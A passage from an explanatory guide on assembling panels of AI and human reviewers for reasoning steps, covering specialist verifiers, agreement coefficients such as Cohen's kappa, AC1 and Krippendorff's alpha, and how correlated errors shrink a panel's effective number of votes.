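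A specialist should catch errors that the other reviewers miss, and overall scores don't show whether it does. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 look complementary in the table because one rejects many proofs and the other rejects few, but they may have the same knowledge and differ only in how much doubt they tolerate. The stricter reviewer may reject every flawed proof that the more lenient one does.

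### Three ways to vary a reviewer

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, build panels from "aspect verifiers", which are language models that each approve or reject a solution on one aspect of its quality. An organiser can vary three things:

- the base model, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the aspect, such as mathematical correctness, logical soundness or units;
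- the strategy, such as answering at once, going through the solution step by step, rephrasing it or trying edge cases.

In one of their examples, five such reviewers examine a wrong solution to a competition problem. Three find the mistake, and a fourth answers without working through the steps. The fifth checks only unit conversions, finds none in the problem, and approves the solution. Its approval counts as a vote even though it checked nothing relevant. Specialists therefore need the "cannot judge" option, and the organiser should leave those verdicts out of the count.

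Lifshitz and colleagues also choose a different set of reviewers for each subject, keeping the combination that works best on validation questions. This is safer than choosing specialists by their job titles.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* used three reviewers, which checked relevance, arithmetic and consistency with earlier steps. Its opening example is a solution with one fault of each kind. Tickets cost $40, and a customer who buys 12 gets 5% off each ticket after the tenth. The solution begins with another customer's bill, which is irrelevant. It then gives the discount as $2 per ticket and, one step later, as $0.02, which is inconsistent. Next it calculates 480 − 2 × 2 as 478, which is an arithmetic error. The final answer, $476, is still correct. All three reviewers used the same model, Falcon-40B, but the arithmetic reviewer also ran code, so it could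 catch errors that the model would miss by reading.

### Agentic Verifier

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) vary the strategy by working through a solution in two directions. In their system, Agentic Verifier, a forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step is enough to justify the next. A backward agent starts from the answer and works out what must be true for it to hold. If a solver uses correct algebra to find that a length is −3, the forward agent might accept every line, but the backward agent should reject the answer because a length can't be negative.

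Each agent first plans its checks, then carries them out one at a time, and finally reviews the evidence and gives a verdict. It can run Python up to three times during the checks. The agents use the same prompts for the last two stages and differ mainly in how they plan. Zhang and colleagues then trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to play both roles.

Agentic Verifier had to pick a correct solution from 128 candidates for each problem. On 500 competition problems, its untrained base model, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly 72.4% of the time, while Agentic Verifier reached 77.4% without Python and 79.0% with it. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is over a reward model that scores only whole solutions, so the 6.6-point gain over the base model is more informative. On grade-school problems, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 95.4%, against 93.3% for Agentic Verifier.

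Using both agents worked better than using either alone, but the gain may come from having two readings rather than from the two directions catching different errors. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging several readings improved results in general. A fairer test would compare one forward and one backward reading with two forward readings. The test also measured how well the system chose a solution, which is easier than finding the wrong steps in one. The system used 8,349 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per check, compared with 2,560 for the base model. About one Python call in ten ended in an error, and an organiser should record such a check as incomplete, never as a pass.

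### Whether a prompt can make a specialist

The easiest way to create a specialist is to tell a model that it is one. Several studies suggest that this changes the model's manner or strictness more than its knowledge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested judging models with six personas. A lenient persona cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 10.2%, because the model began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The best judges hardly changed. Qwen3-14B's accuracy, for example, varied by only 0.08% across the six personas, so a panel of them might add little to a single reviewer.

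Giving a model a job title has some effect on how well it solves problems. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), a doctor role gave the best results among text prompts on medical exam questions for both models tested. On several other tasks, however, a general role such as teacher or sceptic beat the role that matched the subject. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), judges rated answers written with a persona as deeper in expert content but more prone to fabrication, and all eight models followed instructions less well with one. A reviewer told to act as a cardiologist might therefore write a more expert-sounding objection and support it with an invented guideline.

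Changing the prompt for a whole panel of judges doesn't seem to make their errors less alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 language questions and estimated that their verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. The estimate stayed between 1.94 and 2.18 when the researchers changed the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output, or asked for step-by-step reasoning. But they changed the prompt for all nine judges together, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from giving each judge a different task.

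Using different base models may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a team with different models as planner, verifier and executor completed 83.8% of a set of tool-use tasks, while teams that used one model in all three roles completed 68% to 73%. The mixed team was the best of the combinations tested, and its higher score may come more from each model's strength in its role than from differences in the models' errors. *Agreement Before Diversity* (2026) found that whether a mixture of models beat repeated use of one model depended on the subject.

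Pavlíček and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the model that judged quotations in their fact-checking system with a larger one or one from another family. Between 77% and 81% of the system's supported verdicts were correct whichever model they used, and the verdicts became no more independent of a single judge's. Even a different type of reviewer may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specially for judging made mistakes in the same places.

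A single model can still be a useful second reviewer if it has something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four possible advantages: rival solutions that expose a disagreement, a narrower task, a fresh source or calculation, and stored checks from earlier failures. Unlike a persona, all of these except the narrower task give the reviewer information that the first attempt lacked.

Training has the clearest benefit. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. On 94 proofs not used in training, its balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The gain may be smaller on proofs from other sources. *Guided Verifier* (2026) reports a similar result for problems that combine text and images, where a model trained as a verifier did better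 than the problem-solving model checking its own work, at every stage of the solver's training.

An organiser should first look for a reviewer with different evidence, tools or training, then for one with a different base model. Different prompts help divide up the work, but the organiser should test whether they also lead reviewers to make different errors.

### A coverage table for a medical argument

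Suppose an 80-year-old woman weighs 60 kilograms and has a blood creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, and doctors use it to estimate kidney function. An imaginary guideline halves the dose of a drug if creatinine clearance is below 30 millilitres a minute. A model argues:

1. Clearance equals (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine).
2. That gives 60 × 60 ÷ 108 = 33 millilitres a minute.
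3. The guideline halves the dose only below 30.
4. The patient should therefore receive the full dose.

The arithmetic is right, but step 1 leaves out the factor of 0.85 that the Cockcroft–Gault formula applies to women. The correct estimate is 28, so the guideline calls for half the dose.

The formula also assumes that the creatinine level is stable, which isn't stated in any of the four steps. If the level was 0.9 two days earlier, the patient's kidney function is probably falling, and even 28 may be too high.

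To see which errors a panel might miss, an organiser can list the likely types of error and mark which reviewers should catch each one. The entries in the table below are predictions. They assume that the source checker has the patient's record, the guideline and a reference for the formula, that the critic sees one step at a time with its premises, and that the process reward model was trained only on mathematics.

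| Type of error | Calculator | Source checker | Critic | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Yes | No | Usually | Sometimes |
| Age, weight or unit copied wrongly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong or incomplete formula | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Guideline misquoted | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | No | No | Usually | Sometimes |
| Important fact left out of the argument | No | No | No | No |

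The last row has no reviewer. Adding another critic with the same instruction wouldn't fill it, because the earlier creatinine result isn't in any step or its listed premises. The panel needs a reviewer who sees the whole argument and the full patient record, and who looks for facts that would make the formula or guideline unsuitable. A clinician is the best choice. A language model could do a first pass with a list of the conditions that each formula requires, but *PRMBench* reports that none of the 25 models scored above 64 on missing conditions, while people scored 81.6.

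The table also shows that the process reward model adds little here, since other reviewers cover all the errors it might catch. The money might be better spent on a second source checker, because catching three types of error depends mainly on the first.

Before relying on the table, the organiser should test its entries. A practical way is to follow Song and colleagues' method, in which a language model inserts one type of error at a time into correct arguments and people check a sample of the results. If the source checker flags only two of 20 incomplete formulas, its "Yes" in that row should become "No".

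## Measuring how far reviewers agree

An organiser can measure agreement on real material from the first day because it requires only the reviewers' verdicts, whereas testing whether a reviewer catches a given type of error requires steps already known to be correct or incorrect. Measuring agreement also helps show whether reviewers interpret the instruction the same way. Agreement among human experts matters too, because researchers use the experts' labels to score the other reviewers. But the standard measures can give very different numbers for the same verdicts, and none of them shows whether the verdicts are right.

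### Raw agreement and agreement by chance

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 steps:

| | Second flags | Second passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flags | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| First passes | 30 | 900 | 930 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of steps on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Here they both flagged 40 of the 1,000 steps and both passed 900, so raw agreement is 94%. Most of it comes from the 900 steps that both passed. If each reviewer had flagged 70 steps at random, they would still have agreed on about 87%, since 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.87.

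Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the raw agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.54.

Kappa can be very low even when reviewers agree on almost everything. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced a coefficient, AC1, to avoid this. AC1 uses kappa's formula with a different *C*. Gwet counts an agreement as due to chance only if a reviewer was guessing, and he assumes guessing is rare when nearly all the verdicts are the same. With two possible verdicts and an average flag rate of *p*, *C* is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). In the example *p* is 7%, so *C* is 0.13 and AC1 is 0.93.

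### Larger panels, missing verdicts and graded scores

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by counting the pairs of reviewers who agree on each step. If two of three reviewers flag a step and the third passes it, one of the three possible pairs agrees. Fleiss' kappa averages this share over all the steps and corrects it for chance agreement, which it estimates from the whole panel's flag rate. It requires the same number of verdicts on every step.

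Krippendorff's alpha doesn't. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the worked example, the reviewers disagree on 6% of steps and would disagree on 13% by chance, so alpha is 0.54, the same as kappa. Alpha can use any step that has at least two verdicts.

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated verdicts going missing at random. With complete data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa were almost identical. With half the verdicts missing, Fleiss' kappa was 24% to 26% too low in the three cases tested, while alpha stayed within 1% of the true value. Fleiss' kappa did badly because it can use only steps that every reviewer judged. If each of five reviewers skips half the steps at random, only about 3% of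 steps have all five verdicts.

However, specialists answer "cannot judge" on steps outside their field, and perhaps on the hardest steps within it, so the steps they skip aren't random. An alpha calculated from the remaining verdicts describes only the steps that at least two reviewers felt able to judge, so the organiser should also report how many steps it excludes.

Some reviewers give grades instead of verdicts, such as a score from 1 to 5. Alpha can then count a difference between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa do the same for two reviewers, and AC2, the graded version of AC1, does so for two or more. For example, in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models for mapping and satellite data and never differed by more than one level. Their weighted kappa on that scale was 0.91, but ordinary kappa was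 lower because it counts every mismatch as a complete disagreement.

The table below largely follows the advice in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025).

| Verdicts | Suitable coefficients |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, flag or pass | Cohen's kappa, AC1 |
| Three or more reviewers, none missing | Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, AC1 |
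| Some verdicts missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Graded scores, two reviewers | Weighted kappa, AC2, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Graded scores, three or more reviewers | Krippendorff's alpha, AC2 |

Correlation is not a substitute for a measure of agreement. If one process reward model scores every step exactly 0.2 lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, they would give opposite verdicts on every step that the higher-scoring model scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Lowering the other model's threshold to 0.3 would remove that disagreement.

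### How the base rate changes the coefficients

If the two reviewers in the worked example still disagreed on 60 steps but each flagged half of the 1,000, both would flag 470, each alone would flag 30, and neither would flag the other 470. Raw agreement would still be 94%. The agreement expected by chance would fall to 50%, so kappa would rise from 0.54 to 0.88. AC1 would fall slightly, from 0.93 to 0.88, and would equal kappa because each reviewer flags half the steps.

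Kappa can also change even when the reviewers' abilities stay the same. For example, two reviewers might each detect 80% of wrong steps and flag 5% of correct ones, with unrelated errors. The table shows their expected agreement on two kinds of material.

| | 50% of steps wrong | 5% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 79% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| AC1 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

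When errors are rare, more than half of each reviewer's flags are false alarms. The other reviewer seldom raises the same ones, so kappa falls. AC1 rises because the reviewers agree on many correct steps. Neither coefficient can therefore be compared across sets of steps with different base rates of error.

Another weakness of AC1 when errors are rare is that careless reviewers can score highly. Two reviewers who each flagged a random 7% of steps would have a kappa of about zero but an AC1 of 0.85. Two reviewers who approved every step without reading it would have a perfect AC1 of 1, while their kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

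For reviewers of reasoning steps, kappa or alpha is a safer main measure than AC1, provided that the organiser also reports how often the reviewers flagged anything. Defenders of AC1 point to cases like one in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, where the raters agreed on the scores of 13 of 14 models on one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. The paper calls this a paradox and prefers AC1. But kappa can be zero there only if one rater gave all 14 models the same score. A kappa of zero then seems reasonable, because the scores contain no evidence that the two raters could recognise the same differences between models.

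### What to report

Geijer and colleagues recommend giving at least two measures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha for the whole panel, kappa for each pair and raw agreement, since alpha and kappa can be low merely because almost every verdict is the same.

For two reviewers, the table of four counts is the most informative thing to publish, because very different tables can produce nearly the same coefficients. Suppose the first reviewer flags 100 steps, and the second flags 40 of those and no others. As in the worked example, they share 40 flags and disagree on 60 steps, so raw agreement is again 94%. Kappa is 0.55 and AC1 is 0.93, about the same as before. Here the first reviewer is stricter, and a change of threshold or instruction might bring the two into closer agreement. In the worked example, each reviewer flags 30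 steps that the other passes, so no change of strictness would make their flags match.

The counts also show how often reviewers agree on flags specifically. In the worked example, each reviewer shares 40 of its 70 flags (57%) and 97% of its passes with the other. The 57% is easier to understand than a kappa of 0.54 and is more informative about the panel's ability to agree on an error. For a larger panel, the organiser can report these counts for each pair and one alpha for the whole group.

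Any coefficient needs a confidence interval, especially when there are few flags. Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws steps at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new sample is the same size. A program recalculates the coefficient for each of perhaps 1,000 such samples and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Steps from one solution tend to share their difficulties, so it is better to draw whole solutions. The choice of software can also matter, because some published software uses a different bootstrap proposed by Krippendorff. When Zapf and colleagues tested that method, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

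Many papers describe coefficients using labels from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. The labels are for kappa and don't carry over to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same diagnoses could count as moderate or substantial agreement depending on the coefficient. Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as saying that researchers customarily require at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest acceptable value even for tentative conclusions.

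### How well trained people agree on reasoning steps

Trained annotators often fall short of Krippendorff's standard. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called REVEAL from 1,226 model-written answers to questions that mostly needed general knowledge. They trained annotators in three pilot rounds and collected five judgements for each label. Annotators decided whether a step followed from the earlier ones, assuming that all stated facts were true (logic), and whether a Wikipedia passage supported a factual claim (attribution). Alpha was 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for attribution. In 18% of the answers, fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for at least one step.

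These values are low partly because most steps were correct. Among the answers that Jacovi and colleagues kept for testing, 87.5% of the logic steps were correct. If annotators reject one step in eight, an alpha of 0.46 means that any two agree on about 88% of steps.

Jacovi and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed. Of 52 disputed logic steps, some of which had more than one problem, 42% involved a problem with a calculation or unit, 31% had an unclear reference, and 29% followed an invalid inference in an earlier step. Of 199 disputed attribution steps, 26% were disputed over general knowledge or inference beyond the passage, and 24% over the definitions of the labels. Many of these disputes were about the rules for judging, such as how to treat an error carried over from an earlier step, and clearer instructions might have settled them.

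Mathematical experts had similar trouble with ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues assigned each solution to three people with doctoral-level knowledge, who had to find the first error or mark the solution correct. The experts hesitated so often over hard problems that the organisers gave them reference solutions. If the first three didn't all agree, a fourth expert joined, then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same answer. ProcessBench leaves out about 30% of the solutions, most of which never received three matching answers. The table shows how often the first three experts all agreed on the remaining solutions.

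| Problem set | Faulty solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The rate of unanimity was lower for the whole collection, because the experts were not unanimous on any of the dropped solutions. It is also harder for experts to agree on faulty solutions, because they must choose the same step. Three experts may all know that a proof fails but disagree about where it first goes wrong.

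*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found higher agreement in medicine. Language models inserted errors into reasoning about medical cases, and pairs of physicians then labelled 5,763 steps from 1,000 of the altered arguments. The two physicians in each pair agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.71).

That doesn't show that medical steps are easier to judge. The two physicians worked separately, but both saw the same proposed labels and could accept or correct them. Shared suggestions can push people towards the same verdict, right or wrong. Wrong steps were also common in the altered arguments, making up about a third of all steps across the benchmark, and kappa tends to be higher in such material than when errors are rare. Physicians who labelled ordinary model output from scratch might agree less.

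### What becomes of disputed cases

All three datasets leave out difficult material. Jacovi and colleagues tested automatic reviewers only on the 82% of answers without a low-agreement step. The excluded answers were longer, averaging 5.1 steps compared with 3.4. *MedPRMBench* dropped 1,600 of its 14,982 candidates, about 11%, because a vote of three language models didn't support the physicians' corrections. Some of those corrections were probably mistaken, but the filter may also have removed errors that a physician noticed and the models missed, the cases where a human reviewer adds the most.

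Researchers have a good reason to discard disputed steps, since they can't score a reviewer without a trusted label. But a benchmark made only of clear cases is easier than real use, where a panel has to judge every step. Suppose a reviewer is right on 85% of the clear steps and on 60% of the disputed ones, once someone has settled them. If 30% of the steps are disputed, the reviewer will score 85% on the benchmark but only 77.5% on all steps.

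Keeping the disputed cases in a separate set is better than deleting them. Jacovi and colleagues published theirs with all five labels and the annotators' written reasons. An organiser who keeps them can see whether the panel also disagrees about such steps or passes them without any sign of doubt.

Disagreement between reviewers can also help decide where people should spend their time. In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had two models from different families label reasoning about sound recordings. Where the models agreed on every step, people checked a sample of 200 solutions. Where the models disagreed on any step, two people labelled each solution that passed a quality check, and a third settled their disagreements. In the sample of 200, the two people agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agreement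 between the models is a reliable signal. Their figure suggests that those solutions were easy for people to judge, but a better test of that reliability would be how often people overturned the models' shared verdict.

### Agreement and accuracy

Reviewers who make the same mistakes agree perfectly, so high agreement doesn't prove that a panel is right. Even experts can all be wrong. In fewer than 1% of cases, the ProcessBench experts agreed that a solution was correct although its final answer didn't match the reference. Most of these cases involved Olympiad-level problems. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but in other cases the experts had probably missed an error.

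A larger problem appears when researchers score a strong reviewer against human labels. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a method that rejects a proof if any of several checks finds an error. They then read some proofs that human graders had marked fully correct but the models had rejected, and sorted the models' objections into critical errors, minor errors that were easy to fix, and nonsense.

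| Model | Rejections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Of these 70 rejections, 28 identified a critical error that the graders had missed, although all 70 count as false alarms under the benchmark's labels. The three stronger models produced 27 of those 28. When Qwen disagreed with the experts it was usually wrong, while Gemini was often right.

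Mislabelled proofs can greatly inflate a model's measured error rate. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs labelled correct in the full set of 1,000. If the 20 reviewed rejections are typical, half of the rejected proofs had a critical error, and the model's real false-alarm rate was closer to 8%.

The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues judged the objections to their own method's verdicts. They also reviewed only one kind of disagreement. Proofs that both the graders and the models wrongly accepted would not appear in the table, so the table can't be used to estimate how many of the benchmark's labels are wrong. But it is a good reason to read a sample of a strong reviewer's apparent false alarms before making the reviewer more lenient.

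### Reading low agreement

Low agreement may come from unclear instructions, real ambiguity, or differences in reviewers' skill or specialism. The organiser can't tell the cause from the coefficient alone, so they have to look at the disputed steps and the reasons given for each verdict.

If reviewers describe a step the same way but give it different verdicts, the instruction is probably unclear. For example, two reviewers may both note that a proof omits an easy case, but one passes the step and the other flags it. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) dealt with such cases by holding regular annotator meetings and updating their written guidelines. After changing an instruction, the organiser should measure agreement on new steps, because reviewers who have discussed a step will tend to agree on it even if the new instruction is no clearer.

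If disagreement persists after the rules are clear and centres on a few steps, those steps are more likely to be ambiguous. For example, "the rate increased by 5%" could mean a relative increase of 5% or an increase of 5 percentage points. Another vote won't settle which was meant, so it is better to have the author rewrite the step.

To look for unequal skill, an organiser can recalculate alpha without each reviewer in turn. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) did this for 15 essay answers from a Thai bar exam, graded by three human examiners and three language models. Alpha for the models was 2.1 times as high as for the examiners. But when one examiner was left out, the other two had an alpha of 0.76, within the models' range of 0.73 to 0.80. Removing three disputed answers to a single question, with all three examiners included, also raised their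 alpha, to 0.73. With so few answers, it's hard to tell whether one examiner graded differently in general or the question was ambiguous.

The reviewer who disagrees with the others may be the best one. If two weak models approve nearly everything and a third finds real errors, removing the third will raise agreement but make the panel worse at finding errors. Before removing any reviewer, the organiser should test them all on steps already known to be correct or incorrect.

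Low agreement between specialists can be what the organiser wants. Suppose 40 of 1,000 steps contain an arithmetic error and another 40 misquote a source. A calculator flags exactly the 40 arithmetic errors, and a source checker flags exactly the 40 misquotations. Together they find every error with no false alarms. Yet they never flag the same step, and if the organiser counts each unflagged step as approved, their kappa is −0.04, which is slightly worse than chance.

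Agreement between specialists is meaningful only when they answer the same question, so it should be measured among reviewers with the same specialism. The organiser can compare two source checkers on factual claims, and two critics on whether conclusions follow. Jacovi and colleagues did much the same when they calculated separate alphas for logic and attribution. If a panel has only one source checker, the organiser can either bring in a second for a sample of steps or test the first on inserted misquotations.

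## Testing whether reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers who agree may all be wrong. To test whether they make the same mistakes, an organiser needs steps already known to be correct or incorrect, and can then check whether reviewers misjudge the same ones. The usual summary is the effective number of votes, an estimate of how many independent reviewers would provide as much information as the actual panel.

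### From wrong verdicts to effective votes

The test has four stages:

1. Collect steps that are known to be correct or wrong.
2. Have every reviewer judge them separately, and record a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one.
3. Calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair of reviewers.
4. Average the correlations and convert the average into a number of votes.

Labelled collections such as Hard2Verify can supply the steps, but wrong steps made by the model whose work the panel will check are better, as Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. The most dangerous errors are those that this model tends to make and the reviewers tend to miss, and errors from other sources may not include them.

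Suppose two reviewers err on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the steps, and both err on a share *s*. The correlation between their errors is

(*s* − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 wrong steps and share 12 of those misses, the correlation between their misses is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. It would be 0 if they shared 4 misses and 1 if they shared all 20.

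With *k* reviewers and a mean correlation of *r*,

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine reviewers with a mean correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 independent votes.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble one another. The average of *n* independent votes, each with variance *v*, has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, the average of *k* votes has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

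| Mean correlation | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

As a panel grows, the number of independent votes it is equivalent to approaches a limit of 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between reviewers' errors. At a correlation of 0.391, even a thousand reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones, so lowering the correlation helps more than adding reviewers.

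The result is only an average and assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that it can miss a reviewer whose value lies in a few close decisions. Coding errors as 0 or 1 also discards how reviewers were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that two models that are always wrong, but in different ways, would count as making identical errors. This can happen when reviewers must locate the first error in a solution, because one may wrongly choose step 3 and the other step 7.

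### Measuring misses and false alarms separately

An organiser should do the calculation separately for the wrong steps and the correct ones, because conditional independence applies within each group, and pooling them can badly distort the result.

Pooling correct and wrong steps can make reviewers' errors look correlated even when they are independent within each group. Suppose each reviewer misses 50% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones, with independent errors within each group. If half the steps are wrong, the pooled correlation is 0.25, only because every reviewer errs more often on wrong steps. Nine such reviewers would appear to be worth only three independent votes.

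Pooling misses and false alarms can also hide a correlation between reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and two reviewers miss the same 10 of them. Each reviewer also independently flags 95 of the 950 correct steps. Their misses have a correlation of 1, but the correlation between their errors across all 1,000 steps is only 0.09, because false alarms greatly outnumber misses.

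Shared misses are most harmful when an organiser treats repeated approval as proof. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are wrong, each check catches 70% of the wrong ones, and the system returns an answer only if every check approves it. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% would be wrong, about 20 times as many. The errors that get past the first checks are mostly the kind that fool reviewers, so later checks catch a smaller share of them, and adding more checks can't remove errors that every reviewer misses.

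That example has no false alarms. When Han allows false alarms to be more likely on some correct answers than on others, extra checks can eventually make the returned answers less reliable. This happens if fewer correct answers than wrong answers almost always pass. To predict how adding another reviewer will affect reliability, an organiser therefore needs to know how correlated reviewers' false alarms are as well as how correlated their misses are.

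As in a vote, verdicts of "cannot judge" should stay out of both calculations.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Guneet Kohli applied this test to language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel had nine models from seven families, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct.

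On the first dataset, MNLI, individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391, which gives the 2.18 votes calculated above (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). A second method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

To measure how much shared mistakes reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges made mistakes independently. The simulation used records of how often each judge mistook each label for each of the others, separately for easy, medium and hard items. It drew nine independent votes per item from those records and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel.

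All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

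| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Real panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three. An organiser would need labelled items to identify that judge.

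Mixing model families made little difference. Pairs from the same family had a mean correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined two families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. This evidence is weak because only two of the 36 pairs were from the same family.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared ways of reasoning amplify shared errors. If so, the same may happen with reviewers of reasoning steps, which usually write an analysis before their verdict.

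Reweighting the votes closed little of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Giving accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points, while Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it by 1.3 points. Across all four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

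Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, improving accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over majority voting. They gave more weight to competent reviewers and less to those that depended on other reviewers or on the model whose answers were under review. Kohli didn't adjust for dependence on the model under review, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

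Kohli treats the most common human label as correct, so if that label is wrong and all nine judges are right, the calculation counts nine shared errors. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. But disputed labels can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

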